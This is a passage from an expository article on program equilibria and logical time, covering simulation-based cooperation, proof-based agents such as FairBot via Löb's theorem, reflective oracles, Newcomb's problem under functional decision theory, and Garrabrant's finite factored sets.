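The only solution is a = b = 1. Without the random stopping, the equations would be a = b and b = a, which hold whenever a and b are the same probability. The 0.95 makes the equations a contraction, so they have a single solution for the same reason as the loop that tends to 6.

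The same equation applies if the second player submits a different program. If that program cooperates with probability q, the first cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. The second player then earns $1.15 + $1.85q on average, which is highest at q = 1. A program that always defects earns only $1.15. The second program can't cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, as it could with the counter, because its input is the same in both cases.

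Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to the previous round.

In the interview, Filan points out that a smaller e makes the programs spend more time on simulations for the same result. With e = 0.01, the average chain has 100 programs. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise two such programs and skip the simulations, since every possible chain ends in cooperation.

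In the causal model, the random choices come from outside and determine where the chain of dependence ends. The chain never ends if no program ever stops, but this has probability 0. The two real programs have separate chains, so changing the real A's output to "defect" after it has finished doesn't affect B, which copies a simulated A. But if we rewrite A's source so that it always defects, the simulated A changes too, and B cooperates only 5% of the time.

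### Three or more programs

With three players, each program would need to simulate two others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the number of simulations then tends to grow. With e = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. If a single random choice decides whether a program simulates both of the others or neither, the whole process has a 1 in 19 chance of ever ending.

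Their solution is to choose the depth at random before any simulation begins. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below e. Suppose e is 0.05 and the list starts 0.62, 0.31, 0.03. The count is 2, so the program runs all the players' programs, including its own, with the first two numbers removed from the list, and then again with only the first removed. In these simulations the counts are 0 and 1. A program with a count of 0 acts without simulating anyone, so the process has to end.

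This is again a depth limit, but a simulated program has no record of how many numbers have been removed from its list, so it can't detect that it is a simulation. The programs should also store their results, as the improved Fibonacci program does. If they don't and e is below ½, the average running time is infinite, even though a run ends with probability 1.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if these programs all receive the same random list, an equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that jointly random choices can produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could limit them to. If each program has its own list, some of Tennenholtz's outcomes are impossible for any program that works by simulation.

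They illustrate the difficulty with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate can run off with 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case each ends up with 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability ¾. The other two programs can detect this only by simulating it, and each simulation shows the theft with probability at most ¾. Because they use separate random lists, one can detect the theft when the other doesn't. Both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, in which case the first pirate gets 9. In the remaining 7/16 of cases, the first pirate gets 14 with probability ¾ and 10 otherwise, or 13 on average. The overall average is 10.75, so the first pirate gains by stealing. If the other two respond by running off as well, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

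With a shared list, the other two pirates can respond to the same simulated events, and all three can settle on cooperation. The list is a common cause of all the programs' outputs. Researchers don't yet fully know which outcomes simulation can support without a shared list.

### Proving instead of running

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects if there isn't. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

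We write □P for "the axioms prove P". For two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Then A is true exactly when □B is, and B exactly when □A is. It seems that each program would have to finish its proof before the other could start. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that both searches succeed:

*If the axioms prove "□P implies P", then they prove P.*

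By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when they also prove P itself.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the axioms prove "□P implies P", and add "not P" as an extra axiom. The larger system then proves "not □P", meaning that the original axioms don't prove P. If they don't prove P, adding "not P" can't cause a contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. So "not P" contradicts the original axioms, which means they prove P.

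Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to the two FairBots as follows. The axioms prove each of these steps:

1. □A implies B, and □B implies A. This follows from the programs' source code.
2. If □A and □B are both true, then A and B are both true. This follows from step 1.
3. □(A and B) implies both □A and □B, because a proof of "A and B" contains all we need to prove each part.
4. □(A and B) implies "A and B". This combines steps 2 and 3.
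5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program's search finds such a proof, so each cooperates without having to run the other. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only try proofs up to some length k. If k is large enough, two such programs still cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked results of this kind in the proof-checking language Lean. A proof can mention that another proof exists without containing it, so a short proof is possible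 even though, as they note, one might expect A to have to prove that B proves that A proves something, and so on.

FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided the axioms prove only true statements. It also cooperates with copies of itself that differ in spacing or programming language. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that proof-based programs and the randomly stopping program cooperate with each other. For FairBot, let Q be the statement that the randomly stopping program always cooperates. If Q is provable, FairBot cooperates, and then so does the other program, whether it stops at once or copies FairBot. So □Q implies Q, and by Löb's theorem Q is provable.

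The disadvantage is that it may be impractical to prove anything about a complicated opponent, even one that is easy to run. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against that program but cooperates with itself and with FairBot. Before cooperating, it requires a second proof, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This proof answers a "what if" question about replacing PrudentBot's own rule with a constant.

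The second proof needs a stronger set of axioms. For example, FairBot defects against a program that always defects because the axioms don't prove that the program cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, which they can't prove themselves. PrudentBot therefore adds their consistency as an axiom for the second search.

### Why there is only one answer

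The equations A = B and B = A have two solutions, but A = □B and B = □A, where □ means "it is provable that", have only one. More generally, in provability logic, if every reference that a statement makes to itself is inside a □, then a solution exists, and the axioms prove that any two solutions are equivalent.

We can see why in a standard model of this logic, which gives each statement a truth value at every level 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P is true at a level if P is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □P is true there for every P. An equation whose self-reference is all inside □ therefore determines the value at each level from the values at lower levels, which makes the dependence well-founded.

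In this table, 1 means true and 0 means false:

| Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = □A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = not □A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = □(not A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row stays the same at all later levels. A statement of this kind is provable if it is true at every level, and it is actually true if it is true from some level onwards. So both statements are true, but only the first is provable. The second, "this statement is not provable", is the one Gödel used to prove the first incompleteness theorem.

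These results require the □. Without it, A can be true or false at every level if A = A, and A = not A has no solution. The statement "A if and only if A is not provable" avoids the contradiction because A can be true without being provable.

For two FairBots, A and B are both 1 at level 0, because everything counts as provable there, and they remain 1 at every later level. This resembles the depth limit, except that the logic, rather than the programmer, sets the value at the bottom. Each FairBot defects by default when it finds no proof, but the two still cooperate because every search succeeds at level 0, so the default is never used.

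The outcome therefore depends heavily on what each program tries to prove. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate. At level 0 both find a proof of defection, so they defect at every level, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Oesterheld's explanation is that "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels. If two programs each output a label when they can prove that the other will output it, both end up outputting that label.

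The levels are a way to solve the equations and don't correspond to steps in a run. In a run, each FairBot's output depends on the two source texts and the axioms, as in Tennenholtz's program. If a fault changes A's output after the search, B still cooperates, because B's proof is about A's source code. If we instead rewrite A to always defect, A is 0 at every level. B is then 1 at level 0 and 0 from level 1 onwards, so B defects.

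### Oracles that can answer at random

Proof search may leave a program without a useful prediction, because some true statements have no proof. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider players who can always get an answer. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would always have chosen differently.

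They give the programs access to an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program can ask it, "Is the probability that machine M returns 1 greater than p?" M may itself use the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every machine that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle says yes.
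- If the probability is less than p, the oracle says no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may say either, at random.

Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine is more likely than not to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer yes, so x would be 1 and 1 − x would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer no, so x would be 0 and 1 − x would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So x must be ½, which means the oracle answers yes or no at random and the machine returns 0 and 1 equally often.

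Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all such questions at once. They use an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that may allow a range of values instead of one.

In the example, we can plot x against the machine's probability of returning 1. Under the rules, x must be 0 when that probability is below ½ and 1 when it is above ½, but can take any value from 0 to 1 when it is exactly ½. These values form a vertical line that joins the two parts of the graph. The machine's behaviour gives a straight line that slopes downwards, and it must cross the graph somewhere. If the oracle could only answer 0 or 1, the graph would have a gap at ½, and the line could pass through it.

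The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one such oracle. Suppose two programs each query the oracle about whether the other is more likely than not to cooperate, and cooperate if the answer is yes. It is consistent for both to always cooperate, for both to always defect, or for both to cooperate with probability ½. The first two are the original solutions, and allowing random answers adds the third. The programs' behavior depends on which oracle we choose.

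Fallenstein and colleagues find the same freedom in games generally. They consider players who each use the oracle to choose the option with the higher average payoff, holding the other players' programs fixed. These players always reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of possibly random choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it.

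In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so all players of this kind defect. An oracle's consistent predictions are therefore not enough for cooperation, which also depends on how the programs use them. If each program instead cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, we get Oesterheld's equations again and both always cooperate.

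No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), programs can approximate some of these oracles with a series of guesses that converges to the right probabilities, but cannot approximate others even this way. The paper also describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. Without that assumption, the two copying programs can both predict each other wrongly. If A's oracle corresponds to mutual cooperation and B's to mutual defection, A cooperates and B defects.

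*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to systems that learn to predict a world containing themselves. Its oracle has to answer questions about predictions that depend on the oracle's own answers, so the paper again has to prove that a consistent oracle exists.

### When one program does the opposite

All of these devices can get cooperation from two programs that copy each other. They differ more when A still tries to copy B but B does the opposite of A. The plain equations for this case, A = B and B = 1 − A, have no solution.

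| Device | Both programs copy | A copies, B does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | Never return | Never return |
| Depth limit, with "cooperate" as default | Both cooperate | Depends on the limit |
| Random stopping, e = 0.05 | Both cooperate | A cooperates 51% of the time, B 49% |
| Proof search | Both cooperate | A defects, B cooperates |
| Reflective oracle | Three possibilities | Each cooperates 50% of the time |

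With a depth limit, the result repeats every four levels. Both programs cooperate at limit 0, only A cooperates at limit 1, neither does at limit 2, and only B does at limit 3. Apart from the labels, these are the four states that X = Y and Y = −X cycled through. The limit turns equations without a solution into a well-founded model, but we can't determine which limit to use from the original question.

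With random stopping, only A needs the 5% chance of cooperating outright. B runs A and does the opposite, so their probabilities of cooperating are a = 0.05 + 0.95b and b = 1 − a, which gives a = 1/1.95, or about 0.51. As the chance of cooperating outright approaches zero, both probabilities approach ½, which is also the oracle's answer.

With proof search, B cooperates unless it can prove that A cooperates. As the levels go up, A's values are 1, 0, 0, 0 and B's are 0, 0, 1, 1, and neither changes after that. So B cooperates, but the axioms don't prove it, and A defects. A doesn't really copy B, because it responds only to what it can prove about B.

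The random devices don't make A match B in every game either, and the two do the same thing only about half the time. With random stopping, the real A and B run separate simulations and make separate random choices. With the oracle, separate questions get independent answers. The equations have a solution because their variables are now probabilities, and A can match B's probability without matching B's action.

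## What ordering of computations these models give

In an acyclic model, X comes before Y if X influences Y, directly or through other variables. Logical time extends this idea to computations in general, including ones in separate programs that never exchange data.

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Abram Demski, 2018) introduces logical time with a game of chess. Suppose you think about moving your bishop, play out the rest of the game in your head, lose, and decide against the move. The imagined game never happens on the board, but your real move depends on its result, so the real game is logically later. Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and wants a formal definition only as part of a formal theory of how mathematical facts depend on one another.

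### Treating one game as many

On this picture, predicting something means trying to be logically later than it. Two players who predict each other are competing to be later, but being later isn't always an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver has clearly settled on going straight, the other driver, who is logically later, can only swerve or crash.

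Demski argues that every game is in effect a repeated game. To choose a move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player looks at similar games that are small enough to work out, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Those games are logically earlier, so the player can respond to their results, much as a player in a repeated game can respond to earlier rounds. The player can therefore use tit for tat, and two such players can cooperate.

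The depth-limited programs from the last section do this literally, with the default answer at the bottom as the first round. But B can tell from the counter which game is real and defect only in that one. Demski's argument therefore needs players who can't tell the real game from the smaller ones, or who expect to be punished in a later game for defecting. Players might also tell the games apart by how much time they have had to think.

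The argument also doesn't predict cooperation. The folk theorem implies that almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game, including one where both players nearly always defect. Demski points out that repeating the repeated game doesn't solve this, since it only produces a longer repeated game.

A commenter called dranorter asked whether players would agree on which games came earlier. In the example, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for payment in the city. The driver is good at detecting lies, and the hitchhiker has just lied about intending to pay. To get a second chance, the hitchhiker must show that the lie is now in the logical past and that they have learned from it. If both people imagined the same series of earlier encounters, the hitchhiker could prove this by mentioning some agreed detail. But the two may have no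 reason, or no way, to imagine the same series.

Demski didn't answer this doubt directly, but two replies to other comments are relevant. In one, Demski defends the name "logical time" by saying that "logical truth is timeless, but any logical system must have a proof ordering". This gives each player an order, but the players' orders can differ because different systems prove things in different orders. In the other, Demski rejects a suggestion that players could learn from repeated play without remembering it, because any learner depends on earlier rounds somehow. In chicken, a learner could learn to go straight by checking whether this teaches the other player to swerve. The choice of earlier games can therefore affect how the players behave, which makes dranorter's question harder to avoid.

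### One variable before the prediction and the act

Clock time and the order of dependence differ in Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1,000 in plain view, and box B is closed. You can take both boxes or only B. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already predicted your choice and set up box B. It put $1,000,000 in B if it predicted that you would take only B, and otherwise left B empty.

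The prediction comes before your act in time. If we intervene on the act in an ordinary causal model, the contents of B don't change, so taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds a variable for the output of the function the agent computes when it decides. This variable has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction, because the predictor has an accurate model of the same function. If we set this variable to "only B", box B is full with probability 0.99, and the agent gets $990,000 on average. If we set it to "both", B is full with probability 0.01, and the agent gets $11,000 on average. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore takes only B.

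The new variable works like the shared variable for fib(3) that feeds both additions. Causal decision theory changes the result of one call, while functional decision theory changes the result of every call.

In this model, the function's output comes before both the prediction and the act, and neither of these two comes before the other. The act seems to come first only if we use "what the agent does" to mean both the function's output and the physical act. Garrabrant told Filan that this version of the problem feels like a loop only because logical and physical time "seem to go in different directions".

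Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence "subjunctive", and it doesn't require any physical connection. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if they have no common cause, because both displays depend on the sum. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and if one were a different colour, the other would still be pink.

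We can't make the corresponding intervention on a real program. A fault can change the result of one run, and an edit to the source can change the function, but neither makes the same function return something else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general method for working out what else would be different if it did. They take the diagram as given, so the order of dependence has to come from outside their theory. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a predictor that uses a rough approximation of the function should get an arrow from it.

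### An agent that can simulate its predictor

The order is less clear if the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing. It can then reason that B is already either full or empty, and that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in either case. A predictor that can follow this reasoning leaves B empty, so the agent earns almost a million dollars less than it would have without the extra computing power.

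*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits Vladimir Slepnev with a formal version of this problem and compares it with a case that turns out better. In both, the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills or empties B accordingly. If it finds no proof, it leaves B empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its options leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and finally $0, and takes the first option for which it finds one.

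One program uses Peano Arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and can prove that everything provable in Peano Arithmetic is true. But the program with ZFC can only search proofs up to some large fixed length, while the other has no limit:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC, limited length | Peano Arithmetic, no limit |
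| Predictor searches | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, limited length |
| Agent takes | Only B | Both boxes |
| Box B | Full | Empty |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can prove that the predictor will find a proof of "the agent takes only B" exactly when the agent does take only B. It follows that taking only B leads to $1,000,000. The agent can't prove that any option leads to $1,001,000, so it takes only B. The agent's search is finite, so Peano Arithmetic can prove its result by tracing the run, and the predictor fills the box.

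In the second case, the agent can trace the predictor's finite search and prove whether B is full. If B is full, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. If B is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds nothing better. The agent takes both either way, and this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor leaves B empty.

A comment on the post adds that the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent therefore has no guarantee that the predictor is reliable, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes.

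Demski describes this kind of situation as having two dimensions of logical time. The agent is later in proof length because it can examine longer proofs. The predictor is later in logical strength because its axioms prove more and can give shorter proofs of the same facts. The agent treats the prediction as earlier and therefore fixed, although the predictor has worked out the agent's choice. As with two FairBots, the two runs do not form a circle, because neither program receives the other's output.

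Demski thinks logical induction can combine the two dimensions. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it does more computing. It eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove, so using stronger axioms is roughly equivalent to allowing more computing time. An early predictor can then forecast what a later agent will do from the behaviour of similar agents, but it always has some chance of being wrong. The agent's act therefore adds a little information beyond the forecast, which lets us put the forecast before the act.

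### Five candidates for logical time

The models in earlier sections suggest several ways to put computations in order:

| Candidate | What it orders | Can it compare separate programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | The states of one run | Only after we choose a shared clock |
| Order of dependence | The variables of one acyclic model | Only where one program uses the other's results |
| Depth of calls | The calls in one run | Only if one program runs the other |
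| Computable time map | Variables, by the numbers we give them | Yes, but many of the comparisons are arbitrary |
| Stage of proof search | Provable statements | Yes, for one set of axioms and one search method |

Step numbers order computations even when neither depends on the other. For example, if a program computes 3! and then 10 + 10, the factorial gets a smaller number, although the addition doesn't use it. Adding a line that does nothing also raises the number of every later step.

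To order results by depth, we have to put the deepest call first, since f(0) is the deepest call in the factorial program and the first to return. Depth can also give one function value two positions. When we run fib(5), one call to fib(3) is one level down and the other is two levels down. We can avoid this by counting up from the base case, which puts both calls one level above it.

Ibeling and Icard's time map gives X a smaller number than Y whenever X influences Y, but a smaller number doesn't imply any influence. Suppose two programs never interact and each has a valid map whose numbers are all below 100. Adding 100 to every number in the first map keeps both maps valid and puts everything in the second program before everything in the first. Adding 100 to the second map instead gives the opposite order.

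We can order any two provable facts by the stage at which a proof search finds them, but this may differ from the order in which a program computes them. The number 1,000! has 2,568 digits, and the last one must be 0 because one of the factors is 10. If we list proofs by length, we should find this short argument long before a proof of all the digits. But a program that computes 1,000! and then reads its last digit finds all the digits first. The order of proofs also changes if we add an axiom, and it leaves out true statements that have no proof.

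The order of dependence avoids arbitrary comparisons by leaving some pairs unordered. It is a strict partial order, meaning that nothing comes before itself, and that if X comes before Y and Y before Z, then X comes before Z. Step numbers in a single run follow this order, because a program can't use a result before it has one, and a time map follows it too. Both also order the pairs that dependence leaves unordered, and there are usually many ways to do so.

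### The same function in a different order

The order of dependence belongs to a particular program, so it can change when we rewrite the program. Suppose we want to add the numbers from 1 to 8:

| Method | Partial sums | Longest chain of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36 | 7 |
| In pairs | 3, 7, 11, 15, then 10, 26, then 36 | 3 |
| Right to left | 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35, 36 | 7 |

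All three methods take seven additions and give 36. When we add in pairs, though, the first four additions don't depend on one another, so a computer could do them at the same time. The next two use those results, and the last one adds the sums of the two halves.

Adding from left to right and adding in pairs have some of their order in common. Both methods find the sum of the first two numbers, then the sum of the first four, then the total. Adding from right to left shares only the total with adding from left to right. (Both lists contain 15 and 21, but as sums of different numbers.) In all three methods, the inputs come before the total, and no partial sum appears in all three.

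A rewrite can even reverse the order of two results. Both of these programs start with x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3:

```
First program:          Second program:
p := x + y              s := x + (y + z)
s := p + z              p := s - z
```

Both programs end with p = 3 and s = 6, and they agree for all other starting values too. In the first program, p comes before s, and setting p to 10 makes s 13. In the second, s comes before p, and setting p to 10 leaves s at 6. So the function the programs compute doesn't determine which sum comes first. The same is true of pure arithmetic. One program might compute 3! on the way to 5!, while another looks up 5! in a table and divides by 20 to get 3!.

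We could try to remove this dependence by taking the shortest chain of steps with which any program could compute the result. Adding eight numbers with two-input additions takes a chain of at least three steps, because each step can at most double the number of inputs that a result depends on. This minimum doesn't change when we rewrite the program, but it does depend on which operations count as one step. With an eight-input adder, it would be one. The minimum is also only a number, so it doesn't show which results depend on which. If we add two unrelated lists of eight numbers, both totals get a 3, while the total of another unrelated list of four gets a 2, although it has no influence on the other totals.

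### Circles as single moments

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* orders decisions by whether each can use information about the other. For two decisions A and B, there are four possibilities: neither uses information about the other, only B does, only A does, or both do. Clock time doesn't determine which one holds. If two players choose on different days but neither learns the other's choice, game theorists still call the choices simultaneous.

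If A and B each depend on the other, neither can be strictly earlier, because each would then have to come before itself. Demski raises the possibility that logical time contains loops, and describes traditional game theory as putting each player after the other. The other option is to treat the whole loop as one moment.

To do this for any model, we put two variables in the same group if each influences the other, directly or through other variables. A variable that isn't on a circle gets its own group. Group G comes before a different group H if some variable in G influences some variable in H, directly or through others.

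This always gives a partial order. If two different groups G and H each came before the other, we could follow the influence from a variable in G to one in H, through H to a variable that influences G, and back through G to where we started. All the variables on this path would influence one another, so G and H would be the same group. Similarly, if G comes before H and H comes before K, the influence runs from G through H to K, so G comes before K.

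Merging variables into groups removes circles, but the order may still have no beginning. In the endless chain g(n) = g(n + 1), each variable has its own group and every group depends on an earlier one, so dependence is not well-founded.

Merging also loses information. In the four-line program about Alf's neighbours, everything except A ends up in one group, so we learn only that A comes first and lose the two separate chains of the unrolled model. Merging also hides the number of solutions. If variables can be 0 or 1, the equations X = Y and Y = X have two solutions, while X = Y and Y = 1 − X have none, but merging reduces each pair to a single moment.

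An intervention can split a merged group into separate moments again. If we hold B fixed in the model A = B and B = A, we remove B's equation, and B comes before A. If we hold A fixed instead, A comes before B. The order within the group therefore depends on which variable we set, so a better diagram wouldn't reveal a single order.

### Defining time from structure

We could define time broadly as a series of events in which each event determines the next in the same way. A loop fits this definition well, because the same instruction leads from each pass to the next, and two passes together determine a later result just as one does. Logical implication and the order in which people discover ideas also fit, but those two can run in opposite directions. Both programs for the sums p and s would fit too, so the definition applies to computations but doesn't help us choose between their orders.

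Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, gives a precise definition that starts with a finite set of possibilities instead of a causal diagram. A variable is treated as a question about which possibility is the real one. A factorisation is a set of basic questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. Each factor must have more than one possible answer.

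The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine it. X is before Y if every factor in X's history is also in Y's history. X is *strictly* before Y if Y's history also contains a factor that is not in X's history.

Garrabrant's first example has two bits, so the possibilities are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let X be the first bit, Y the second bit, and V whether they match. If we know any two of these, we can work out the third, so any two can be the factors:

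| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of V | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and V | X | X, V | V | X and V are strictly before Y |
| X and Y | X | Y | X, Y | X and Y are strictly before V |
| Y and V | Y, V | Y | V | Y and V are strictly before X |

We can sometimes use probabilities to find the right row. Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 0.7, and the second bit matches it with probability 0.9 whatever the first bit is. X and V are then statistically independent, which in this framework normally means that their histories have no factor in common. Since Y and V together determine X, every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or V. None is in V's, so all of them are in Y's. By the same argument, every factor in V's history is also in Y's. V isn't constant, so its history contains at least one factor, which is in Y's history but not in X's. X is therefore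 strictly before Y.

Unlike the order of dependence, this order stays the same when we rewrite the program. If we limit x, y and z to the digits 0 to 9 and use them as the factors, the history of p is x and y, and the history of s is x, y and z. So p is strictly before s in both programs, even the one that computes s first. For our eight numbers, the sum of the first two is strictly before the sum of the first four, however we do the additions.

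But this means we can't use the order to work out what happens when we set p inside a program, since setting it to 10 had different effects in the two versions. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. The sum p isn't counterfactable, because p = 10 could mean 1 + 9, 2 + 8 and so on. Every way of changing x and y to make p equal 10 gives s = 13, so the choice doesn't matter if we only care about s. That matches the result of setting p to 10 in the first program, but not in the second.

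The definition also lets us undo some circles. If we can work out X from Y, then X can't have any factors that Y lacks, so X is before Y. A less detailed version of a fact is therefore never later than the full version. An agent uses a model of the consequences to decide what to do, and its decision then affects the real consequences. Garrabrant suggests treating the model as a less detailed version of the consequences, which lets us put the model first, the decision second and the consequences last.

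In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant applied this to an agent that partly simulates its predictor. The agent can't contain a complete record of its own computation, but it can contain some general facts about what it will do, and those facts can come before the complete record. This ordering doesn't separate a prediction of "only B" from the act of taking only B if the two always agree, because they then carry the same information. If the prediction is sometimes wrong, the act doesn't determine it, so the rule about less detailed versions doesn't apply directly.

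None of this yet gives an order among mathematical facts. The values of 3! and 5! are the same in every possibility, so their histories are empty, and each is before the other. The theory also covers only finite sets, which is a problem for unlimited computations. For example, we can tell whether an infinite sequence of bits has finitely many 1s from any endless tail of the sequence. We can always drop more bits from the start, so there is no smallest set of factors that determines the answer, and therefore no history.

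Garrabrant hopes to order mathematical facts using probabilities from logical induction, which can treat the result of an unfinished calculation as uncertain. The paper calls the method "still far from ready" for this. One obstacle is that someone who hasn't computed two distant binary digits of π might give each of the four combinations probability ¼. Every pair among X, Y and V is then independent, so by the earlier argument X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before X. Garrabrant expects such cases to be common in logical induction. In the interview, Garrabrant proposed adding symmetries to the framework to allow for them, but didn't know how to infer an order after that change.
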